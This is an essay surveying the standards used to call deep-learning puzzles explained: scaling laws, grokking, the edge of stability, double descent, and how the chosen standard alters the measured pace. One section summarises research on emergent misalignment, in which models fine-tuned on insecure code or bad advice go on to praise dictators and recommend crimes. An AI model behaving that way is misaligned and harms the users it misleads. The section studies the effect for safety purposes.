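| Scaling laws | Accurate forecasts and several rival theories | "We still do not know" |

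Researchers accepted a derivation as enough to call neural collapse resolved, even though it assumes that each training example's features can take any value. They did not accept accurate forecasts as enough for scaling laws or learning rates. They make weaker claims for toy models. For example, classes become better separated from one layer to the next in trained classifiers, and Simon and colleagues write that a simple model "reproduces qualitative features" of this, not that it explains them. None of these judgments depends on finding a circuit.

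The constant quantities are arguably the most complete success in the table. Take a network with two weights, a and b, whose output is a × b. Doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged, and because of this symmetry, a² − b² stays constant if the training steps are very small. If the weights start at 3 and 1, the difference is 8, so when training brings the product to 4, the weights must be about 3.11 and 1.29. Researchers can calculate this without running the training. They first noticed such quantities in linear networks, and tracing them to symmetries let them find similar ones in networks with ReLU, normalisation layers and attention. In ordinary training with small batches, these quantities change slightly, but in predictable ways.

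### Should the bar be the same for every phenomenon?

Researchers apply different standards to different puzzles. Linearised networks already produce power-law scaling, so scaling laws would count as explained if any derivation in a simplified setting were enough. Theories of the edge of stability have to match training trajectories. If theories of neural collapse had to do the same, they would have to predict how the features move during training as well as where they end up.

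Part of this difference is justified. With neural collapse, the puzzle is the arrangement itself, and the derivation gives its exact angles with no adjustable parameters. With scaling laws, a theory that yields only some power law leaves out the number people want to know, the exponent. Scaling also has more rival theories. Besides those based on dimensions and skills, Simon and colleagues list one based on networks that store more features than they have neurons. If several incompatible theories can all produce a power law, producing one is weak evidence for any of them, so there is good reason to treat the prediction of exponents from first principles as "a decisive test", as Simon and colleagues do.

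Simon and colleagues claim only that theory has explained the geometric arrangement in neural collapse, which is fair. A hurried reader could easily take them to mean that theory has explained the whole phenomenon, including how training reaches that arrangement, a claim that would be harder to defend.

The 14 authors don't seem to have reached their verdicts by favouring their own research. Two of them, Eric Michaud and Blake Bordelon, have each proposed theories of scaling laws, yet the review treats those laws as unexplained. However, Jeremy Cohen, who led the research on central flows, is also an author, so the review's favourable account of the edge of stability is not independent.

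### Seven requirements for a theory

Simon and colleagues call the theory they hope for "learning mechanics", by analogy with the branches of physics, and give seven desiderata for it.

1. **Fundamental.** It should start from the basic description of training. Temporary assumptions are acceptable, but the theory should eventually explain them too.
2. **Mathematical.** It should make unambiguous quantitative statements about important properties of networks.
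3. **Predictive.** Simple, repeatable measurements should support its claims.
4. **Comprehensive.** It should cover the training process, the internal representations and the final weights in a single picture, though not in every detail.
5. **Intuitive.** It should offer simple insight in preference to technical complexity.
6. **Useful.** It should greatly reduce the need to tune settings by trial and error, help people design datasets, and give AI safety research firmer foundations.
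7. **Humble.** It should be explicit about where it stops working.

These are goals for a whole theory, so an explanation of one phenomenon doesn't have to meet all seven. They favour derivation, and none of them requires finding a circuit. The requirement to be predictive is weaker than a requirement to predict new cases, because an existing measurement could satisfy it.

Simon and colleagues require a theory of deep learning to be humble. They expect learning mechanics to break down in many small-scale or handcrafted cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple picture of the cases they care about. Grokking occurs mostly in small, handcrafted cases, so a mature theory could meet their criteria and still leave grokking, one of the field's most famous puzzles, unexplained.

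### Wilson's case that the puzzles are old

Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that researchers have unnecessarily treated several phenomena as mysteries. These phenomena include double descent, the success of networks with more parameters than training examples, and benign overfitting, where a model can fit pure noise perfectly but still does well on new examples when the data have real structure. Wilson argues that much simpler models show the same phenomena and that decades-old theory covers them.

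One of the simple models is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150 and a penalty that increases with the power. It can fit pure noise exactly. But when the data follow a simple curve, it relies mostly on the low powers, because their penalty is smaller. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, a preference for simple solutions that doesn't rule out complicated ones. In a well-known 2016 experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on partly random labels. Wilson repeats it with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, and gets the same pattern.

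The older theory limits how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training examples. In one version,

test error ≤ training error + √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of training examples, C is the size of the trained network in bits after compression, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

Suppose a network learns to sort 50,000 training images into ten classes without error, and that it compresses to 10,000 bits. With δ at 5 per cent, the square root is 0.26, so the formula guarantees a test error of at most 26 per cent. Now suppose the labels are random. Each label contains about 3.3 bits, so a network that has memorised all 50,000 needs roughly 166,000 bits. The square root rises to 1.07, and since no error rate can exceed 1, the formula guarantees nothing. Zhang and colleagues had proposed that any good measure of generalisation must distinguish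 natural labels from random ones, and this formula does. The guarantees can also be fairly tight in practice. For a network with millions of parameters, Lotfi and colleagues guaranteed an error of at most 16.6 per cent on a standard set of images, with 95 per cent confidence.

Wilson considers it essential that people can calculate such guarantees for actual networks, because they show how much of a network's behaviour the theory explains. On this view, explanation comes in degrees. However, one can measure a network's compressed size only after training it, so the formula explains why a compressible network generalises but not why training produces one. Wilson partly answers this second question with experiments in which researchers picked weights at random until the training loss was low. The resulting networks generalised about as well as networks trained in the usual way, which suggests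 that simple solutions greatly outnumber complicated ones among those that fit the data. Wilson calls it "a fascinating open question" why larger networks seem more strongly biased towards compressible solutions.

Wilson treats the puzzle about overfitting as largely resolved because a general principle covers it. Simon and colleagues agree that networks are biased towards simple functions, citing Wilson, but they also want to know how the architecture and the training process produce that bias. Wilson doesn't claim that anyone fully understands deep learning. He lists features that do set neural networks apart, including how well they learn representations of data, how broadly they can learn from examples in a prompt, and the low-loss paths that connect separately trained solutions.

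### The standard in interpretability

According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, an explanation in mechanistic interpretability is valid only if it meets four conditions, which *Evaluating Explanations* also adopts. It must be about the network itself rather than the larger system around it, refer to real entities inside the network, trace a continuous chain of causes, and make testable predictions.

These conditions exclude explanations that rely on correlations, on a part's purpose or on general laws. The derivation of neural collapse would fail because it relies on freely movable features, which no real network has. A scaling law would fail because it is a general law. The conditions favour explanations like the account of modular addition as rotation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are defining their own subject, not explanation in general, and they describe its focus on the network itself as a historical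 accident.

Simon and colleagues, in turn, describe mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative, whereas they think a mechanics must be quantitative. They don't consider this a fault, because functions that have meaning for people are hard to put into formulas. For example, nobody can write down an equation for distinguishing dogs from cats by their pixels. Simon and colleagues compare their own project to physics and interpretability to biology. Still, each group's standard excludes some of the other's best work, so a reader needs to know which group has declared a puzzle resolved.

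### Narrow hypotheses, broad theories and usefulness

Jeffares and van der Schaar judge an explanation more by how widely it applies than by the method that produced it. They distinguish narrow ad hoc hypotheses from broad explanatory theories. A narrow hypothesis fits the phenomenon that prompted it but has no reliable implications for anything else. A broad theory concerns a general principle, such as how error depends on a model's complexity, and researchers use the phenomenon to test or revise it. The distinction builds on Karl Popper's criticism of hypotheses that people add to a theory only to save it from a conflicting result. Jeffares and van der Schaar admit that deciding where an explanation falls between the two extremes is partly subjective.

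Researchers prefer broad theories because these are more likely to be useful. Two explanations can be equally accurate while only one helps anybody build a better model. In double descent, for example, test error rises as a model becomes more complex but can then fall again. It may therefore be worth adding complexity after the error starts to rise, although the textbook advice is to stop. An explanation that corrects the textbook account affects this practical decision, while a hypothesis about one curve may not.

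They cite Birhane and colleagues' study of the values expressed in machine learning papers as evidence that the field shares this outlook. Performance appeared in 96 per cent of the papers and generalisation in 89 per cent, and more than half mentioned real-world applications. But authors write partly for reviewers, so these figures may reflect what gets a paper accepted as much as what researchers care about.

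A researcher motivated by curiosity can reply that usefulness has nothing to do with whether a puzzle is resolved. An account of grokking could be true and complete even if it never helped anyone train a model. Simon and colleagues partly agree, although their list includes usefulness. They want a mature theory to be useful, but advise newcomers not to force practical benefits into a scientific paper, because this usually dilutes the science and has little effect on practice.

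The reply is right about what it means to resolve a puzzle, but Jeffares and van der Schaar are mainly asking which explanations are worth the effort. Their criterion can rank explanations, but it can't show that a puzzle is still open, because someone can accept that a narrow explanation of grokking is correct and still think the time would have been better spent on something else.

### Online reviews and a change of mind

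Online reviews of Simon and colleagues' paper also differ mainly in what the reviewers wanted from a theory. One reviewer found the paper more convincing on whether there will be some theory than on whether it will be broad or useful. The reviewer thought that the research had mostly accounted for already known phenomena, and that its main practical success, the method for transferring learning rates and other settings between model sizes, could also be derived from a simple toy model or by experiment. The reviewer added that a theory with no hope of identifying the algorithms in a particular network would not be a theory of deep learning as a whole.

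A few days later the same reviewer published a partial retraction, after reading more of the older literature and talking to people who knew it, but without any new experiment. The reviewer had thought of the transfer method as the work of one brilliant individual, Greg Yang, but now saw that it grew out of several years of research by others on very wide networks. The reviewer therefore credited at least one tradition in deep learning theory with cumulative progress and with falsifiable predictions that had succeeded in practice, but still thought it far from established that theory would explain why networks generalise, why particular architectures work or which features networks learn.

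The reviewer also still regarded Zhang and colleagues' experiment as damaging to older theories of generalisation, including the family of guarantees that Wilson defends. Wilson has the better argument on random labels, because the experiment defeats measures that depend only on what a network could fit, while the compressed size depends on what the network learned.

In one discussion, a commenter compared critics of theory to someone in the early twentieth century who dismissed physics because its tools could not explain the sun. The reviewer replied that physicists before the Second World War knew what the sun was made of and how it produced energy, while deep learning theory had only rudimentary equivalents of that knowledge.

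Another reviewer, who works on learning mechanics and admitted a bias towards it, gave a further reason to demand predictions of scaling exponents. An exponent's exact value matters less than its joint dependence on the data, the architecture and the training method, because this dependence means that a theory that predicted the value correctly would probably have the right concepts.

### Why papers claim more than they show

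Titles are a poor guide to the standard that a paper meets, because there is no fixed requirement for using words such as "explaining" and "demystifying". Varma and colleagues put "Explaining grokking" in their title, but their claims in the paper are much more cautious. The reviewer who changed position noted that influential machine learning papers often have short, categorical titles.

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained that papers often present speculation as explanation. One of their examples is batch normalisation, a method that rescales the activity inside a network during training. The paper that introduced the method attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", roughly the change in the distribution of hidden activity during training. But it never specified how to measure that change, so the claim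 was too vague to test. Other researchers repeated the explanation as fact, and one paper called it "well-known", though some later research suggested that it was wrong.

Lipton and Steinhardt accept speculation if it is clearly labelled. They praise the paper that introduced dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The paper compares dropout at length to sexual reproduction, but keeps the comparison in a section headed "Motivation". They also criticise their own earlier papers for passing off intuitions as explanations.

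They suggest several causes:

- Reviewers tend to be impressed by mathematics. When Lipton was a doctoral student, an experienced colleague advised adding more equations to a paper. The paper that introduced the Adam optimiser included a theorem that an applied paper perhaps didn't need, and other researchers later found the proof to be wrong.
- Good results can excuse weak arguments. Conferences usually review a paper only once, so a reviewer who rejects a flawed paper with strong results can't be sure that anyone will fix the flaws.
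- The field grew faster than its supply of experienced reviewers.
- Journalists and investors reward exciting claims.

One harm is that researchers may neglect a question they wrongly believe has been answered. Lipton and Steinhardt recommend that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system to work. This test is closer to predicting new cases than to derivation, and the original account of batch normalisation would probably have failed it.

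"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" takes seriously the objection that lower standards may speed up research. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012, combined several techniques that had not been tested separately. Some later proved unnecessary, but the results were so important that waiting for those tests might not have been worthwhile. This argument is stronger for systems than for explanations, because a system can be useful even if nobody knows which of its parts matter, while an untested explanation may be false.

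### What has changed since 2018

Some of what Lipton and Steinhardt asked for now exists. They wanted machine learning conferences to make room for critical writing, and in 2025 ICML, one of the largest, published Jeffares and van der Schaar's position paper. Interpretability researchers have also started to write checklists. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* includes one that warns against inferring causes from probes alone, claiming to have found "the" circuit without testing alternatives, and generalising from a single data distribution. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to check whether a written account of a circuit contains evidence for each item on a list of guidelines. The tool could catch a missing experiment, but it would probably pass a badly run one if the researchers described it well.

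The incentives seem to have changed less. Simon and colleagues warn newcomers that conferences still tend to reward technical complexity and undervalue simplicity. Jeffares and van der Schaar want conferences to give more credit to studies that only describe when a phenomenon occurs. Nguyen points out that explanations have also become less necessary for progress. Better performance used to require better algorithms, which took expertise and understanding, but now it often comes from more data and computing power.

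Nguyen also judges that exploratory research is more common in the field than research that tests a prediction, and that researchers propose many explanations after the fact. This is one expert's assessment, not a count. If it is right, many published explanations have been tested only against results their authors already knew.

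## How the choice of standard changes the measured pace

The choice of standard also affects how fast the science seems to move. One can measure pace by counting the months from the first report of a phenomenon to the first result that meets a stated standard of explanation. This lag is easy to calculate, but people can disagree about when to start and stop the count.

### Dating grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, described the effect in a preprint in January 2022. Four later results could each stop the clock:

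- In May 2022, Ziming Liu and colleagues published a toy theory that links generalisation to how well a network organises its internal representation of numbers. The lag is 4 months.
- In October 2022, Žunkovič and Ilievski published models of grokking simple enough to solve exactly. The lag is 9 months.
- In January 2023, Nanda and colleagues published the rotation algorithm that they had found inside a trained network. The lag is 12 months.
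- In September 2023, Varma and colleagues published their confirmed predictions, including ungrokking. The lag is 20 months.

Explaining grokking therefore took 4, 9, 12 or 20 months, depending on the standard used.

The start date is also debatable. The *‘grokking (NN)’ directory*, an online bibliography, lists both a 2021 version of the original paper and the 2022 preprint. The 2021 version appeared at a workshop about eight months before the preprint. Varma and colleagues credit the discovery to the 2021 version, while Jeffares and van der Schaar cite the 2022 one. Starting from the workshop adds about eight months to every lag, making them 12, 17, 20 and 28 months, and triples the toy theory's lag.

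### Emergent misalignment

The newest phenomenon in the comparison is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples behaves badly on many unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in February 2025. Nadaf (2026) summarises their main result in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions that had nothing to do with code. Most of the effect disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course. The measured rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions, and was 20 per cent on eight selected questions but 6 per cent on a preregistered list of 48.

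*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that a group of surveyed experts failed to predict emergent misalignment. It also finds that a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that misbehaving generally is a more stable and efficient solution. Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, suggested the simple cause that training rewards malicious behaviour in code and does nothing to maintain good behaviour elsewhere.

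The first serious candidate for a mechanism came within months. OpenAI researchers first posted *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026) in June 2025. The paper compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and identified features associated with a "misaligned persona". Strengthening or weakening these features changed the model's behaviour.

Nadaf gives two rival explanations for why the effect is broad. In one, the model infers from the bad examples what kind of author it is imitating, and then imitates that author on every subject. In the other, the weight changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour too.

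Nadaf took a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning and had it read the same answers twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The differences in internal activity overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects. Removing the shared directions throughout fine-tuning cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that these directions existed before the fine-tuning and affect the outcome. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't isolate what makes the effect broad. It also covers only one model.

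Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute both the persona explanation and the idea of a general direction for misalignment. They compared directions extracted from models trained on different datasets, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice scored 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the model more misaligned.

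Part of this conflict may come from the choice of data. Nadaf found a shared direction in models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and Li and colleagues also find that these three datasets lie close together. They disagree most about code. Changing only the format of the training examples, from advice to code or from code to advice, cut misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) says it is unclear whether separately fine-tuned models use the same attention heads.

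*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest toy model, a small model trained from scratch on an artificial language. Each prompt has a domain, which stands for a subject such as medicine, and a task, which stands for a kind of request such as giving advice. Every task has two coherent answers, which in one task are the last and the first step of a sequence. Askin and colleagues trained the model to give one kind of answer everywhere (the last step, in this example), then fine-tuned it to give the other kind in one domain and one task.

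The second kind of answer spread to other subjects. Neither kind is harmful, so a narrow lesson can spread without the model having any concept of evil. But the spread fell sharply when the task changed, so the toy model reproduces spread across subjects better than spread across tasks. Askin and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

Predictions came last, in June 2026, when *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues) reported that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. In August, Li and colleagues reported a simple version of this, based on how far each question lay from the training examples in the original model's internal activity. The closer the question, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an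 average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The original models showed almost no such pattern.

There are two reasons for caution. First, Li and colleagues reported the layer with the best correlation in each case, although the pattern held across many layers. Second, open-ended questions tended to lie closer to the training examples in three of their four datasets, and Askin and colleagues found that questions with more room for a harmful answer get more harmful answers, so distance may partly measure how open-ended a question is. Open-endedness can't be the whole explanation, because insecure code showed no strong link between it and distance.

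In November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still described the reason for the broad generalisation as open.

### Five phenomena against four standards

The table gives the earliest strong candidate for each standard and the lag in months. Open cells show the months that had passed by December 2026. Specialists may know of earlier candidates, which would shorten some lags.

| Phenomenon and first report | Toy model | Derivation | Mechanism | Prediction |
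|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double descent, December 2018 | Linear regression, March 2019: **3** | Same work: **3** | Open after 96 | More data can raise test error, December 2019: **12** |
| Grokking, January 2022 | Theory of number representations, May 2022: **4** | Exactly solvable models, October 2022: **9** | Rotation algorithm, January 2023: **12** | Ungrokking, September 2023: **20** |
| Edge of stability, February 2021 | Self-stabilisation equations, September 2022: **19** | Same work: **19** | Open after 70 | Central flow, October 2024: **44** |
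| Neural scaling laws, January 2020 | Smooth functions on d-dimensional data, April 2020: **3** | Same work: **3** | Open after 83 | Chinchilla, March 2022: **26** |
| Emergent misalignment, February 2025 | Artificial language, May 2026: **15** | Open after 22 | Persona features, June 2025: **4** (disputed) | Distance from training data, August 2026: **18** (provisional) |

Several entries depend on a judgement that somebody else could reasonably make differently.

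The prediction for double descent comes from Nakkiran and colleagues, who proposed that test error peaks when a training procedure can only just fit its data. Adding data can bring a network to that point and increase its test error. They published the idea and the experiments together, so readers can't confirm from the paper that the prediction came first.

Arora, Li and Panigrahi had already proved related results about the edge of stability in May 2022, but for modified versions of gradient descent or of the loss. Accepting those results would shorten the derivation lag from 19 months to 15. The central flow fills the prediction cell because it can be calculated from the initial weights without measurements from the real training run, whereas the self-stabilisation equations use coefficients measured in the network.

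The standards are applied most generously in the scaling-law row. Sharma and Kaplan derived a power law within three months, but nobody calculated an exponent from the statistics of real text until 2026, at least six years after the first report. Chinchilla was a successful prediction, but it was based on a fitted curve, and the curve is what needs explaining. A prediction from a theory of why the curve exists also didn't come until 2026.

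For emergent misalignment, counting the result by Zhang and colleagues would cut the prediction lag to 16 months. Nadaf's paper, from July 2026, also includes a forecast based on the first step of fine-tuning. But that forecast mostly predicted how easily any training could shift each question's answer, so little of it was specific to misalignment. The toy-model date is also uncertain, because Askin and colleagues revised their May paper in November. If they added the artificial language only in that revision, the lag is 21 months.

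### What happens when the open cells disappear

The derivation lags are 3, 3, 9 and 19 months, plus at least 22 months for emergent misalignment, which is still open. The open case will have the longest lag whatever its final value, so the median is 9 months. Excluding it would lower the median to 6 months.

| Standard | Median with open cells dropped | Median with open cells kept |
|---|---|---|
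| Toy model | 4 months | 4 months |
| Derivation | 6 months | 9 months |
| Mechanism | 8 months | At least 70 months |
| Prediction | 20 months | 20 months |

The median in the mechanism row changes most. Only two of the five phenomena have an entry, with lags of 4 and 12 months, so the median is 8 months if the other three are dropped. If all five are included, the median is at least 70 months, because the middle value belongs to a phenomenon that is still open.

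The mechanism standard may not apply to all three phenomena. The edge of stability concerns the course of training, and there may be no set of parts in the finished network that produces it. If so, its cell should read "not applicable", and 8 months would be a fair median for the other two. But whoever makes the table should decide this before looking for results, because afterwards it would be tempting to mark any embarrassing gap as inapplicable.

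Dropping open cases can even make a stricter standard appear to be met sooner. The derivation for the edge of stability explains the plateau in sharpness but takes the earlier rise as given. If we require a derivation of both for realistic networks, the edge of stability, with its lag of 19 months, becomes an open case. Dropping it leaves lags of 3, 3 and 9 months, and the median falls from 6 months to 3.

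Five hand-picked cases can illustrate these effects, but they can't be used to estimate the field's pace. The medians are sensitive to even one start date. Dating grokking from the 2021 workshop raises the toy-model median from 4 months to 12, the derivation median (with open cells kept) from 9 to 17, and the prediction median from 20 to 26.

### Choices that shorten the lag

The easiest way to shorten a lag is to accept any simple system as a toy model. Belkin and colleagues' first paper on double descent included decision trees, so counting those as a toy model would make the lag for double descent zero. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, from June 2025, showed the effect in a model with half a billion parameters. That is a small language model trained on ordinary text, and nobody chose its ingredients to isolate a cause, but counting it as a toy would cut the lag from 15 months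 to 4. With both substitutions, the median lag stays at 4 months and the mean falls from 8.8 months to 6.

Counting partial answers as explanations also shortens the measured lags. Liu and colleagues' toy theory of grokking, which has a lag of 4 months, connects generalisation with well-organised representations. Bertolotti and Cazzola point out that other researchers later found networks with well-organised representations that did not generalise. Good organisation therefore isn't enough by itself, though the theory may still be right about part of the process. A table that gives each phenomenon one date for "explained" can't show whether the explanation was partial or complete.

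The choice of cases also matters, because famous phenomena attract far more research. Bertolotti and Cazzola found 241 papers that cite the original work on grokking and use the word in their title or abstract. Few phenomena get that much attention, and one that nobody studies will stay unexplained even if it would be easy to explain. Phenomena may also become famous partly because somebody found a satisfying explanation. A list of well-known successes therefore leaves out many of the slow cases.

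### Choices that lengthen the lag

Requiring a single unified theory instead makes the measured pace slower. Bertolotti and Cazzola review eleven proposed mechanisms for grokking and conclude that no single one fully explains it. By that standard, all the dated results are partial, and grokking has been unexplained for 59 months. The standard may be too strict, since the full explanation could combine several mechanisms.

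Backdating the discovery also lengthens a lag. For double descent, Jeffares and van der Schaar cite Marco Loog and colleagues, who traced its prehistory to around 1990. Counting from then increases the lag from 3 months to almost 30 years. But a fair comparison would also backdate the explanation. Physicists were deriving the error peak in simple linear models at about that time, so the lag becomes short again.

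The lag for scaling laws also depends on which paper counts as the first report. The table counts from the OpenAI paper, but researchers at Baidu had reported power-law improvements in several kinds of network 25 months earlier, in December 2017. Counting from the Baidu report, the lag before a derivation is 28 months instead of 3.

What needs explaining can also expand after an explanation is published. Five months after the toy theory of grokking, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules in *Omnigrok*, and a full explanation then seemed to need to cover those too. Researchers have since described "anti-grokking", in which a network that has grokked later loses its ability to generalise. According to Jeffares and van der Schaar, the definition of grokking was informal from the start, and researchers gradually came to associate the term with a longer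 delay, near-perfect training accuracy and a more abrupt jump.

New questions are often a sign of progress, since a good answer suggests them. But if the time spent on them counts toward the original question, a productive line of research looks like a failure. It is fairer to leave the first question's date unchanged and measure each new question from its own start date. Ungrokking, for example, would have a start date of September 2023, and its lag would be zero because Varma and colleagues predicted it before anyone had seen it.

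### Proofs produced by AI

AI systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades without success, and this affects the derivation column most directly. Suppose that in January 2027 an AI system proved that sharpness rises towards 2/η in realistic nonlinear networks. A proof checker could confirm every step. The stricter version of the edge-of-stability cell would then close at 71 months, perhaps before anyone could explain why the proof works.

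Solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding it. The proxy used to be fairly reliable because a person who found a proof had usually understood something new along the way, so the date of the proof was a reasonable date for the understanding too. When an AI system finds the proof, human understanding can come much later.

An unreadable proof may still explain something, because much of the benefit of a derivation comes from what the theorem states rather than the steps of its proof. Anyone can set the noise to zero in Hastie and colleagues' formula for double descent and see the peak disappear, without reading how they derived it. The formula would be just as useful if an AI system had found it. But a theorem that only guarantees a rise in sharpness under a dozen technical conditions would leave people unsure which conditions matter, and an unreadable proof wouldn't help them find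 out.

AI could also shorten lags by making more attempts. If a system tries to derive an effect in a thousand simplified settings, it will probably succeed in some, including settings that have little in common with a real network. If any toy model counts as an explanation, the first success would give an early date. Someone still has to show that the model's assumptions hold where the phenomenon occurs, which usually means training networks and measuring them. AI agents can help with that too, but a proof checker can't confirm that a real network satisfies a theorem's assumptions.

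For derivations, it would help to record both when somebody verified the proof and when somebody first used the result to work out what would happen under changed conditions. For human proofs, these dates may be close together. A growing gap would suggest that proofs were arriving faster than people could learn from them.

### How to report the pace

A claim about pace should include the standard used, because "explained in 4 months" and "explained in 20 months" can describe the same phenomenon. Giving all four dates is better still. A fair summary for grokking would be that the first preprint appeared in January 2022, after a workshop version in 2021. A toy model followed 4 months after the preprint, a derivation after 9, a mechanism after 12 and confirmed predictions after 20. After 59 months, there was no unified theory.

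Open cases should stay in the table with the time elapsed so far, which is their minimum lag. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive. They know only that these patients survived at least that long, and leaving them out would make the disease look deadlier than it is. Statisticians call such cases censored and have standard methods for including them, but with only five phenomena, ranking the open cases by minimum lag is enough.

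A proper estimate of the field's pace would also need a list of phenomena that weren't chosen because they were famous or had explanations. Jeffares and van der Schaar mention a 2019 workshop on identifying and understanding deep learning phenomena, which invited reports of "interesting and unusual behavior observed in deep nets". Researchers could take every phenomenon reported at such a workshop, write down in advance what would count as an explanation under each standard, and follow all of them for ten years, including those that other researchers stop studying.
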